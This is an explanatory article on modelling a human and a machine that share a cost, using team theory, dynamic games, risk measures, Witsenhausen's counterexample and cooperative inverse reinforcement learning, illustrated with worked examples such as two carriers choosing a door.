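# When a human and a machine share a cost: joint optimisation or a dynamic game

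## What it means for a human and a machine to share a cost

When a person and an automated system work on one task, both affect the same result. A driver and a lane-keeping controller steer one car, and a client and an automated adviser trade in one account. Engineers can model the pair as a single decision maker and compute the joint plan with the lowest cost, which is an optimisation problem. Or they can model the person and the machine as two players, each with something to minimise and each responding to the other, which is a game theory problem. A game is needed when the two have opposed aims, and sometimes even when they share an aim, because two parties who both need a short journey or a small error can still fail to coordinate their actions.

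Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room with two doors, the left one slightly nearer. They cannot talk, and both must step off at the same moment. If they pick different doors, the table jams and they lose far more time than the nearer door would save. Going left together is clearly best, but whether the robot should go left depends on which door the person expects it to take. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes work on a similar task, where the robot had to choose between moving the table the way the person preferred at the start and guiding her towards the opposite way.

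### A shared cost and a shared objective

A *shared cost* is a quantity that both parties want low, such as time, money or tracking error (the distance between where a vehicle is and where it should be). An *objective* is the single number that a party minimises, after accounting for its own effort and attitude to risk. A machine's objective is the formula its program minimises. Two parties can share a cost and have different objectives. If the person must walk backwards through the left door, and minds that as much as two minutes' delay, time is still a shared cost, but her objective for that door is two higher than the robot's.

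*Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) models a machine that serves a person whose preferences it cannot observe. The paper describes their objectives as aligned in its abstract but as conflicting when it defines an equilibrium. Under the distinction above, both descriptions can be correct. The person and the machine share the costs, but she evaluates them by her own attitude to risk, while the machine, which cannot observe that attitude, evaluates them across all the attitudes she might have.

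Objectives also diverge when each party counts only its own part of a common total. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, give the example of vehicles that belong to one haulage company. The company wants to keep the fleet's total travel time low, but each vehicle's cost function omits the congestion it causes for the others. Two vans, for instance, might each choose between a slow road, which always takes 4 hours, and a fast road, which takes 2 hours for one van alone but 3.5 hours each for two. With one van on each road, the total is 6 hours. But the driver on the slow road would save half an hour by switching, so both vans end up on the fast road and the total rises to 7. Xu and colleagues derive a necessary and sufficient condition for every such selfish outcome to be best for the team as well, and a bound on the gap when the condition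 fails. Their model is deterministic.

### Two carriers and two doors

In a *team problem*, several decision makers share one objective but may have different information. Two carriers who care only about minimising time face a team problem, even if only one of them can see the corridor. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) similarly defines a team as agents who act together on a common cost but do not necessarily share all their information.

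A *strategy* in such a problem is a rule for choosing an action based on what a member observes. In the notation of *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021), ξ is the random state of the world, member i observes yᵢ = ηᵢ(ξ), and the rule γᵢ gives the action uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). The *team optimum* is the set of rules that gives the lowest value of the common objective among all the sets the information allows. For two carriers who see everything and lose the minutes shown below, the team optimum is "both go left".

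| Minutes lost by the pair | Robot goes left | Robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes left | 1 | 10 |
| Person goes right | 10 | 2 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. "Both left" is an equilibrium because a carrier who switches to the right door raises the loss from 1 to 10.

This holds for every team optimum. Let J be the common objective and γ* a team optimum, so that J(γ*) ≤ J(γ) for every set of strategies γ open to the team. Suppose member i switches from the rule γ*ᵢ to some other rule γᵢ while everyone else stays put. The new set, (γᵢ, γ*₋ᵢ), where −i stands for all the others, is also open to the team, so J(γᵢ, γ*₋ᵢ) ≥ J(γ*). Since J is also member i's own objective, i gains nothing by switching, and the same is true of every other member. The argument does not depend on the doors or the number of members,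 but it does require the common objective. It does not apply to the vans because neither driver minimises the total.

However, not every equilibrium is optimal. "Both right" costs 2 minutes, twice the optimum, but it is an equilibrium because a carrier who alone switches to the left door raises the cost to 10. Team theorists call such a point *person-by-person optimal* because no member can improve on it alone, though the members could together. In a third equilibrium, each carrier chooses left with probability 8/17, and the average cost is about 5.8 minutes.

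The inferior equilibria still matter when a designer computes the team optimum and programs the robot to go left. The proof that the person has no reason to do anything but go left holds only if she expects the robot to go left. Let p be the probability she puts on that. Going left costs her 10 − 9p on average and going right costs 2 + 8p, so left is better only if p exceeds 8/17, or about 47 per cent. For a person who has watched other robots use the right door, p may well be lower. She then goes right while the robot goes left, and they jam the table. Nikolaidis and colleagues make the general point that even when person and robot have identical rewards, most real problems have several equilibria, and without some means of signalling nobody can know which one the parties will choose.

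Some team problems have no such trap. A team is *static* when no member's action affects what another observes. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* credits Roy Radner with showing in 1962 that, in a class of static teams with smooth and strictly convex costs, the person-by-person optimum is unique and is the team optimum. Suppose the person and the robot choose only the heights x and y, in metres, of their ends of the table, and the cost is (x − y)² for the tilt plus (x − 1)² for the strain on the person. The robot's best reply is y = x and the person's is x = (y + 1)/2. These agree only at x = y = 1, where the cost is zero. The carriers can reach this point through small corrections in height, but a choice between a left door and a right door allows no small corrections.

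### When the carriers act in turn

A *dynamic game* models parties with their own objectives who act over several periods and respond to what they observe. For example, the carriers choose a door, feel the table jam and choose again. A *leader-follower equilibrium*, or Stackelberg equilibrium, is the outcome when one party commits first and the other responds optimally. For example, the person steps visibly towards the left door and the robot goes with her.

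With a common objective and no hidden information, taking turns solves the carriers' problem. The leader works out the follower's best reply to each door and picks the door with the lowest resulting cost. Minimising over the follower's actions and then over her own gives the joint minimum, which rules out "both right".

Once the objectives differ, it matters who leads. For the person who minds walking backwards, "both left" now costs 3, while "both right" still costs 2. Both outcomes remain equilibria, since a jam is worse for her than either. If the robot leads, it commits to the left door and she follows, which costs her 3 and the robot 1. If she leads, she commits to the right door and the robot follows, which costs each of them 2. Each side's cost is therefore 1 lower when it leads. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and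 Wang (2025) let the lead change during the task. Their robot can lead the pair's path, but it switches to following when the person's preferred path conflicts with its plan and a running measure of the person's stubbornness passes a threshold. This practical rule for dividing the lead is looser than an equilibrium but addresses the same problem.

### What one party knows and the other does not

A *type* is a fixed private characteristic of one party, such as whether the person minds walking backwards. Types would be of little practical use if each person had a different one. In pilot studies, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people followed a limited number of dominant strategies even when very many sequences of steps could complete the task, so the robot only had to work out which of a few types a new user belonged to.

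A *belief* is a probability distribution over the other party's type, and the machine updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the person minds. People who mind lean towards the right door 80 per cent of the time, and people who do not mind lean that way 20 per cent of the time. If the person leans right, the probability that she minds rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.63.

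*Signalling* means choosing an action partly for what it reveals to the other party, as when the person leans further than is comfortable so that the robot's sensors will register it. The carriers' example shows how much time a signal can save. Suppose again that both count only minutes, and that on one day in five a trolley stands behind the left door, where only the person can see it. Going left together then costs 20, and the other costs stay the same. If both could see the trolley, they would go left on clear days and right on the others, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. But the robot cannot see it, so it must act the same way every day. If the robot always goes left, the person does best to join it on clear days and accept a jam on the others, for an average of 2.8. If the robot always goes right, the person does best to go right too, for an average of 2. The team optimum under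 this information is therefore for both always to go right, which takes an average of 0.8 minutes a day longer than if both could see the trolley.

Now suppose the person can nudge the table before they step off, which adds half a minute. She nudges only when the trolley is there, and the robot goes right after a nudge and left without one. The average falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3 minutes. The nudge does not help move the table, and is worth the extra time only because it lets the robot infer that the trolley is there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same behaviour in their model of a robot that has to learn what a person wants, where the person may accept less reward on one action to convey more information.

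### Attitudes to risk

Even parties who count the same minutes and have the same information can disagree when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the carriers have reached the stairwell. The stairs take 5 minutes for certain. The lift takes 2 or 6 minutes with equal probability, so its expected cost is 4 and its variance is also 4. A common way to model caution is to score each option by its expected cost plus θ times its variance, where θ, the *risk aversion coefficient*, sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The lift then scores 4 + 4θ and the stairs score 5, so the lift is the better choice only when θ is below 0.25. A robot with θ = 0 takes the lift, while a person with θ = 0.5 scores the lift at 6 and takes the stairs.

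This score is one example of a *risk measure*, a rule ρ that turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, interpret ρ(Z) as the deposit that a certifying agency would demand from a robot's owner before allowing the robot to operate. Capponi and colleagues build their model on *convex* risk measures, which have three properties.

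- Monotonicity: if Z ≥ Z′ whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≥ ρ(Z′). An option that never costs less than another cannot count as less risky.
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for any fixed amount a. A minute spent fetching the lift key, come what may, adds exactly one to the score.
- Convexity: ρ(tZ + (1 − t)Z′) ≤ tρ(Z) + (1 − t)ρ(Z′) for every t between 0 and 1. Spreading a load over two options scores no worse than the blend of their separate scores.

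These conditions come from finance. In *Convex Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Knispel trace them to work by Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath in the late 1990s, which several other authors then extended to the convex case. Finance papers usually state the conditions for gains, so the signs there are reversed.

Expected cost plus θ times variance has two of the three properties. Adding a fixed amount to the cost shifts the mean by that amount and doesn't change the variance, so translation invariance holds, although Majumdar and Pavone list it as failing in their table of properties. Convexity also holds. For example, suppose half the furniture goes by one lift and half by another that runs independently, and the cost is the average of the two rides. The variance then halves, and the cautious person's score drops from 6 to 5.

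The rule is not monotone, meaning it can prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. If the lift's lucky ride takes 3 minutes instead of 2, the lift is never faster than before and is slower half the time. Its mean is now 4.5 and its variance 2.25, so the cautious person's score falls from 6 to 5.625, and the lower score is preferred. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with two robot controllers. One costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the other 2, 2, 3 or 4. With θ = 1 the first scores 3.75 and the second 3.4375, so the robot picks the second, although its costs are never lower and in one case higher. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identifies where this can happen. Translated from payoffs to costs, its result is that the rule is monotone among options with no outcome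 more than 1/(2θ) below their average. For θ = 0.5 that limit is one minute, and the original lucky ride is two minutes below the lift's average of 4.

Other measures avoid the fault. *Conditional value at risk* averages over the worst share of cases, say the worst 60 per cent. It scores the original lift at 5.33 and the slower one at 5.5, so it correctly ranks the slower lift as worse, and a cautious person who uses it still takes the stairs. Mean plus variance is still used in applied work because it is easy to compute and explain, and Capponi and colleagues themselves use it for their taxi.

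### Three reasons to use a game model

Analysts model the interaction as a game when the human and the machine have different objectives or different information, or when they cannot agree on a joint plan in advance. Of these, only a difference in objectives is a conflict of interest.

The vans, the person who dislikes walking backwards and the carriers who disagree over the lift all have such a conflict. In each case one party prefers an outcome that the other would not choose, and somebody has to give way or change the incentives. When one party is a machine, a designer can also rewrite its objective. If she adds the person's two-minute dislike to the robot's formula, the left door scores 3 and the right door 2 for both carriers, which removes the conflict and moves the team optimum to the right-hand door. Even when objectives differ, an analyst can find equilibria in a *potential game*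 by minimising one common function. Potential games come up again with shared steering.

When the human and the machine differ only in what they know, neither gains from the other's loss. Moving the trolley takes both carriers the same number of minutes, so the problem is still a team problem in the strict sense. Game reasoning is needed because the robot's best response to a nudge depends on the person's rule for nudging, and her best rule depends on how the robot responds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore define their model as a game with identical payoffs. Such a pair lacks a channel for sharing information, and giving the robot a better view of the door would help more than any incentive.

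The inability to agree on a plan is the easiest to overlook, because a computed optimum assumes the two have already agreed. The nudge saved time only because both carriers took the absence of a nudge to mean the door was clear. They could equally have settled on the opposite convention, in which she nudges on clear days and keeps still when the trolley is there, which averages 1.6 minutes. Or the robot could ignore nudges and always go right, in which case she would not bother to nudge, and the average is 2 minutes. All three arrangements are equilibria, and two carriers who have never met cannot tell which one they are in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair of policies is the best a person and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and they leave the coordination problem to later work.

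The term "non-cooperative" is misleading here, because Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, used it for games in which players form no coalitions and act without consulting one another. Two carriers with identical interests who cannot confer are playing a non-cooperative game in his sense, even if they want to help each other. Practice can make up for not being able to confer. Nikolaidis and colleagues had people and robots rehearse a task in a virtual environment, swapping roles between rounds, and report significant improvements in measures of the pair's fluency and in people's trust in the robot.

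One of these reasons can also cause another. Capponi and colleagues illustrate their model with a taxi that does not know its passenger's risk aversion. The machine's objective differs from the person's only because her type, in this case her risk aversion, is hidden. The machine must account for every type of passenger she might be, while she considers only her own ride. Once the machine has learned her type, the two objectives are the same and the game becomes cooperative.

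## Two controllers with one cost and different measurements: Witsenhausen's problem

The carriers with the trolley behind one door agreed about everything and still lost time, because only one of them could see the trolley. The economists Jacob Marschak, in 1955, and Roy Radner, in 1962, laid the foundations of a theory of such teams. In the static teams that Radner studied, if no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule, the rules are optimal for the team. When the cost is a convex quadratic and the uncertainty is Gaussian (bell-curve), those rules are also linear, so each member multiplies their observation by a fixed number and perhaps adds a constant.

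Suppose a person and a robot push a crate sideways onto a line at the same moment. The crate's signed distance x from the line has mean 0 and variance 1. Each sees x with an independent error of variance 1. The person then pushes the crate by u₁ and the robot by u₂. Both want to minimise the average of (x − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂², which penalises the remaining distance and the effort of both.

If the robot pushes by c times its reading, the person's best push after a reading of y is (1 − c)y/4. This is because half the variance in her reading is error, so y/2 is her best estimate of both x and the robot's reading. The problem is symmetric, so each rule is the best response to the other when c = (1 − c)/4, which gives c = 1/5. The average cost is then 0.60, compared with 1 if nobody pushes and 0.56 if the two could pool their readings. A designer could also find this answer by trial, improving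 one rule at a time. Starting from a robot that does not push, the successive multipliers are 0.25, 0.19 and 0.20, converging to 1/5.

This works because neither controller's rule affects the readings. For any given position and readings, the cost is a convex function of the two pushes. Averaging over positions and readings preserves convexity, so any local minimum of the average cost is also a global minimum.

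### Witsenhausen's two steps

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that linear rules do not always remain optimal when one member acts first and the other sees the result. His counterexample has only two decisions. A person and a robot at a workbench can stand in for his two controllers.

1. A part lies at position x₀ on the bench, measured in centimetres from the centre. The position is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
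2. The person sees x₀ exactly and slides the part by u₁, which costs k²u₁². The part is now at x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
3. The robot's camera gives y = x₁ + N, where N is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The robot sees neither x₀ nor u₁.
4. The robot reaches to u₂, and a miss costs (x₁ − u₂)². Reaching itself is free.

Both minimise the same objective, the average of k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)². Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so sliding the part by 1 centimetre adds 0.04 to the sum being averaged, and missing it by 1 centimetre adds 1.

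Two simple plans are about equally bad. If the person leaves the part alone, the robot relies on its camera and has an average squared miss of 25/26, or 0.962. If she always slides the part to the centre, the robot never misses, but the cost of her effort is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

A linear rule lies between these, with x₁ = ax₀. Her effort then costs (1 − a)² on average. The robot's best reply is to multiply its reading by 25a²/(1 + 25a²), and its average squared miss happens to equal the same fraction. The total is

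J(a) = (1 − a)² + 25a²/(1 + 25a²).

The minima satisfy 25a(1 − a) = 1, so a is either 0.958 or 0.042. At both, the fraction simplifies to a, and the total is exactly 1 − a(1 − a) = 0.96. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) reports the same figure. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) lists 0.961852 for the best linear rule, which is slightly too high because it exceeds the cost of leaving the part alone.

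### Marks on the bench

Witsenhausen's alternative was a rule with only two outcomes. The person slides the part to +5 if it starts to the right of the centre and to −5 if it starts to the left. Her average effort is

0.04 × E(|x₀| − 5)² = 0.04 × (25 − 10 × 3.989 + 25) = 0.404,

where 3.989 is the average distance from the centre, 5√(2/π). The robot now only has to tell +5 from −5, and the camera has to err by five standard deviations before the reading falls on the wrong side. That happens about once in 3.5 million trials. A robot that simply reaches for the nearer mark then misses by 10 centimetres at a cost of 100, which adds about 0.00003 on average. Its best rule, u₂ = 5 tanh(5y), hedges slightly when the reading is close to zero and brings this down to 0.00002. The total is 0.404, less than half the cost of the best linear rule.

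The marks are better placed at ±3.99, the average distance from the centre, where her effort falls to 0.363. The robot errs more often because the marks are closer together, but the total is still only 0.365. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, credit this version to Bansal and Başar.

More marks reduce her effort further, because one is usually near where the part already lies. The camera limits how many marks are practical, since it would have difficulty distinguishing marks only two or three centimetres apart. Kron and colleagues found a rule with four marks on each side of the centre, and the last row of the table gives its costs.

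| Person's rule | Her effort | Robot's misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slide to the centre | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the part alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (a = 0.958) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two marks at ±5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Two marks at ±3.99 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Eight marks, slightly sloped | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

The marks in the last row are short sloping stretches rather than points. If the robot reaches to c whenever its reading is near c, the person's best choice of x₁ minimises 0.04(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − c)². She therefore leaves the part 1/26 of the way from c back to its starting position x₀, because a small miss adds almost nothing to the second term and the shorter slide slightly reduces the first.

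Since then the gains have been tiny. Kron and colleagues reached 0.16692462, and Mehmetoglu and colleagues reached 0.16692291 with a fifth step on each side. Tseng (2019) obtained 0.166897 in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* and describes the result as very close to the best-known controller, which he and Tang found in 2017. So the best known value is still about 0.167. Tseng also cites a lower figure of 0.1527, but it is for a version in which the position has two dimensions.

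The advantage of nonlinear rules over linear ones has no upper limit, a result Lu and Li credit to Mitter and Sahai in 1999. For example, on a longer bench with σ = 50 and k = 0.02, the best linear rule has a cost of 0.9996. With a mark every 10 centimetres, the person's effort contributes about 0.0004 × 100/12, or 0.0033, and the robot's misreadings add about 0.0001. The linear rule's cost is nearly 300 times that total.

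### One action with two jobs

With two marks at ±5, the person at the bench pushes a part from its starting position at 1 to 5, further from the centre, at a cost of 0.64. The robot could reach to 1 just as easily as to 5, so the push is worth its cost only because it puts the part where the robot can recognise its position. Kron and colleagues call this a signalling incentive. She has no separate signal, unlike the carrier with her nudge. Each slide changes both the part's position and what the robot can infer about it, so she has to choose one movement for both purposes.

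This is also why the cost doesn't have a single valley. The two best linear rules, a = 0.958 and a = 0.042, each cost 0.96. In a convex problem, the rule halfway between them, a = 0.5, would cost at most 0.96. Even with the robot's best reply, it costs 0.25 + 6.25/7.25 = 1.11. Half a slide takes a quarter of the effort of a full one but still leaves the part spread too widely for the robot to guess where it is.

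Improving one rule at a time, which solved the crate problem, can therefore get stuck. Suppose the robot multiplies its reading by 0.958. The person's best reply among all rules, including nonlinear ones, is to set x₁ = 0.958x₀, and the robot's best reply to that is again to multiply by 0.958. This pair of rules is an equilibrium with a total cost of 0.96, nearly six times the best known cost. If she alone switched to the marks at ±5, the total cost would rise to 1.37, because the robot would still scale its reading instead of picking a mark. If the robot alone began to look for marks, it would find none. This is the same "both right" trap as in the two doors example, except that nobody can list all the equilibria here and pick the one with the lowest cost.

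Much of the numerical work tries to escape such traps. Kron and colleagues improve one rule at a time, but they begin with k = 3, where the penalty on sliding is so high that the person hardly moves the part, and then lower k to 0.2 in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. The steps appeared once k had fallen to between 0.4 and 0.6. Mehmetoglu and colleagues start with random rules and gradually remove the randomness, and their steps split off one by one. In *Learning approaches to the Witsenhausen counterexample from a view of potential games*, Li, Marden and Shamma treated a discretised version of the problem as a game, even though the players have no conflict, and let them learn by repeated play. They reached a cost of 0.1670790, the lowest known at the time.

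In a survey of problems with this information pattern, Başar shows that linear rules are optimal for some objectives and not for others. Lu and Li cite his earlier result with Bansal that linear rules are optimal when the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains one because the robot has to hit the place where the person put the part. If the robot instead had to report where the part started, at a cost of (x₀ − u₂)², the product would disappear. The person's best rule would then be to slide every part outwards in proportion to its distance from the centre, so that the camera noise matters less.

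### When the second controller knows what the first one knew

In 1972 Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu showed that linear rules are optimal for a team with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise if its information is *partially nested*. This means that whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second also knows everything the first knew when acting. The problem is then as tractable as Radner's static problem.

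The reason is that the second member can undo the effect of the first. Suppose the person sees the starting position x₀ with an error of variance 1, and the robot receives her reading as well as its own. The robot knows her rule, so it can work out from her reading how far she slid the part and subtract that from what its camera shows. This leaves it with the same two independent readings of x₀ whatever rule she follows. Its average squared miss is 1/(1/25 + 1 + 1) = 0.49. No slide can reduce this, so she should leave the part alone. In the original problem, where she sees x₀ exactly, sharing it with the robot brings the total cost to zero.

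A channel that carries only actions does not meet the condition. A robot that sensed each slide exactly, but not what the person saw, would still have to infer x₀ from her behaviour, and she would still have a reason to shape that behaviour to inform the robot. Most machines that work with people are in this position, since they can measure a person's movements far more easily than what the person has noticed. The condition also fails if the robot receives her reading only after it has reached for the part.

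### What researchers can compute in 2025 and 2026

For Witsenhausen's own problem, Lu and Li claim to have found exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, the camera noise is so large compared with the spread of the part that a linear rule is best for every k. For larger σ, a nonlinear rule is better when k is below a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. By their formula the threshold is about 1.98 for σ = 5, so the usual k = 0.2 is far below it. They tested 192 combinations of k and σ by direct search and found 39 where a nonlinear rule did better, all where the formula predicts.

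They also argue that under the optimal rule in the nonlinear region, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ keeps moving between two different limits as x₀ grows. A rule with finitely many sloped steps cannot do this, because its ratio approaches a single limit beyond the last step, so every rule with marks in the table is at best an approximation. The paper is a preprint of October 2026. They say that an AI model helped them expand their arguments into detailed derivations, and they ask readers to report problems, so the theorem still needs independent checking.

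Crossing the threshold may matter little in practice. In 67 of the 106 combinations that Lu and Li tested on the nonlinear side, their search found nothing better than the linear rule. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports a similar result for k = 1 and σ = 1, where its method, using 600,000 sampled positions and noise values, gave almost the same cost as the best linear rule. Lu and Li's threshold for σ = 1 is about 1.57, so the exact optimum at k = 1 should be nonlinear, but finding it would hardly reduce the cost.

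Problems with many periods are harder, because each party keeps learning from what the other does. The robot needs an estimate of the state, an estimate of the person's estimate, an estimate of her estimate of its own, and so on without end. The coordinator method avoids this by planning only with what both parties know, which suits an assistant learning what its user wants. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) instead limits this chain of estimates by having each player assume that the other's estimate of the state equals its own. It considers two opponents, one of whom minimises the cost that the other maximises. Its algorithm alternates between a forward pass, which works out how the estimates evolve under the current strategies, and a backward pass, which works out the best strategies given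 those estimates. It looks for estimates and strategies that satisfy both passes.

The result is an approximate equilibrium, and only among linear strategies. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that linear strategies are not optimal in general unless the information has a special structure, such as partial nesting. They use linear strategies because these are easy to compute and still capture the essential interaction between the players. For a team, the same restriction can raise the shared cost well above the optimum. In Witsenhausen's example, the best linear rules give a cost of 0.96.

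## An assistant that must learn what its user wants

At Witsenhausen's bench, the person knew where the part lay and the robot had to infer it. Many assistants must instead infer what their user wants. A kitchen robot, for example, may not know whether its user is making soup or a sandwich. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this situation in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls the same model an *assistance game*, as do later papers.

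The game has two players, a human and a robot, who both see the state of the world s and each other's actions. At each step both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ is a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both know its prior distribution. Both try to maximise the expected total reward. The reward is a shared cost with its sign reversed, and θ is the human's type, so this is a team problem in which one member's type is hidden from the other.

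Ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning* also infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, but the robot only watches, and the method assumes that she acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in this. The first is that the robot may adopt her reward as its own, so that after learning from her mornings that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise her reward, whatever it turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that watching her make coffee efficiently teaches the robot little, because she never shows it where the spare beans are or what happens if the pot stays on the heat. The assistance game addresses this by treating her as a player who can choose to teach.

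This model also differs from the economist's model of an employer and an employee. An employee has desires of his own, so the employer has to design incentives. The robot has no desires of its own, and a designer who knew θ could program it in. The robot's choices depart from the human's interests only because information is missing.

### Paperclips and staples

In Russell's example, the human and the robot each act once. The human makes 2 paperclips, 2 staples or 1 of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

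Two clips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1. If she ignores the robot, she therefore makes two clips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. She makes one of each only when θ is 0.5, where all three options are worth the same.

A robot that knows this rule can work out its best replies. After seeing two clips, it takes θ to be uniform between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Only the mean matters, because the value of the robot's output is linear in θ. The robot therefore makes 90 clips, which are worth $67.50 on average, rather than 50 of each, which are worth $50. By symmetry, it makes 90 staples after seeing two staples. After seeing one of each, it takes the mean to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth $50, because 90 of either would be worth only $45 on average.

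These replies give the human a reason to change her own rule. If she makes two clips, the pair ends up with 92 clips, worth $92θ. If she makes one of each, the pair ends up with 51 of each, worth $51 whatever θ is. She is indifferent between these options when 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. She is indifferent between making two staples and making one of each when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

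| Human makes | Robot replies with | Total value | Her best choice when θ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | below 0.446 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | from 0.446 to 0.554 |
| 2 clips | 90 clips | 92θ | above 0.554 |

The robot has no reason to change its replies in turn, so the two rules are an equilibrium. One of each still implies a mean of 0.5, and two clips now imply a mean of 0.777, which makes 90 clips an even better reply than before.

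A human with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers clips to staples. Working alone, she would make two clips, worth $1.04. In the equilibrium she makes one clip and one staple, worth $1.00, which is 4 cents less. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth $50, instead of the 90 clips, worth $46.80, that it would make if she made two clips. The total is $51.00 rather than $47.84. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) does the same calculation for θ = 0.49, where the totals are $51.00 and $46.92.

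Averaged over all values of θ, the equilibrium is worth $69.27. The pair would get $69.00 if she ignored the robot, and $69.28 if the robot could see θ. Three possible messages are therefore almost as useful as perfect knowledge. Russell writes that the robot acts just as it would if it knew her preferences exactly, which is true except in two very narrow bands of θ. If θ is 0.555, she makes two clips and the robot makes 90, although 50 of each would be worth 5 cents more. She still does better to make two clips, because switching to one of each would cost her 11 cents of her own output.

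### Teaching differs from working

Many methods for teaching robots by demonstration assume that the demonstrator does the task as well as she can, as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that doing so is not always her best strategy. If the robot makes that assumption and responds as well as it can, the human at θ = 0.52 does better by acting differently.

They then tested the idea on a task closer to real robotics, in which a robot moves around a grid. The reward at each cell is a weighted sum of features, each strongest near one point on the grid, and only the human knows the weights. She steers the robot for the first half of the time while it watches. In the second half, the robot starts from a random place and steers itself using the weights it has inferred.

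The human in this experiment was a program, run in two versions. The "expert" version collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The "instructive" version chose its path τ to maximise

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much reward to trade for clarity. In one illustrated run, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive version visited both of the good areas.

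Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations on 500 random sets of weights, with 3 features and with 10. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones, and how closely its inferences matched the truth. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. In these trials the robot still assumed it was watching an expert, so the gain came entirely from the change in the human's demonstrations.

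A follow-up study varied how competent the robot assumed the human to be, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from a demonstration. One that assumes the human acts perfectly also learns less than it would at the intermediate setting, because many sets of weights have the same perfect path, so the human can't show which set is theirs.

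### A planner who knows only what both know

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the paperclip equilibrium by exhaustive calculation, which soon becomes impossible in larger games. One alternative is to improve one party's rule at a time, as Russell does for the paperclips, but at Witsenhausen's bench that procedure could stop at nearly six times the best known cost. Another is the *coordinator method*, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed in general form in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier versions for particular information patterns, such as teams whose members share what they know after a delay.

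The method uses an imaginary coordinator that has exactly the information that both parties share. The right action for the human depends on her private information, which the coordinator lacks, so it gives each party a *prescription*, a rule that turns private information into an action. Since the coordinator is a single decision maker, its problem is an ordinary optimisation, and its solution gives the best strategies for the original team.

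Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the saving with two controllers who each choose between two actions. Both see a common signal, each also sees a private one, and every signal has two values. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator sees the common signal first. For each of its two values, there are only four prescriptions per controller, or 16 pairs, which makes 32 pairs to evaluate.

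In a problem with several steps, the coordinator also learns from the actions that its prescriptions produce. On days when a trolley may stand behind the left door, for example, the two carriers' coordinator at first knows only that the probability of a trolley is 0.2. It gives the person the prescription "nudge the table if the trolley is there". The coordinator and both carriers then observe whether she nudges, and the coordinator's probability moves to 1 if she does and to 0 if she doesn't. It can then send both carriers through the same door. This is a *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a problem in which one decision maker acts on a state that it can only partly observe. Standard algorithms exist for such problems.

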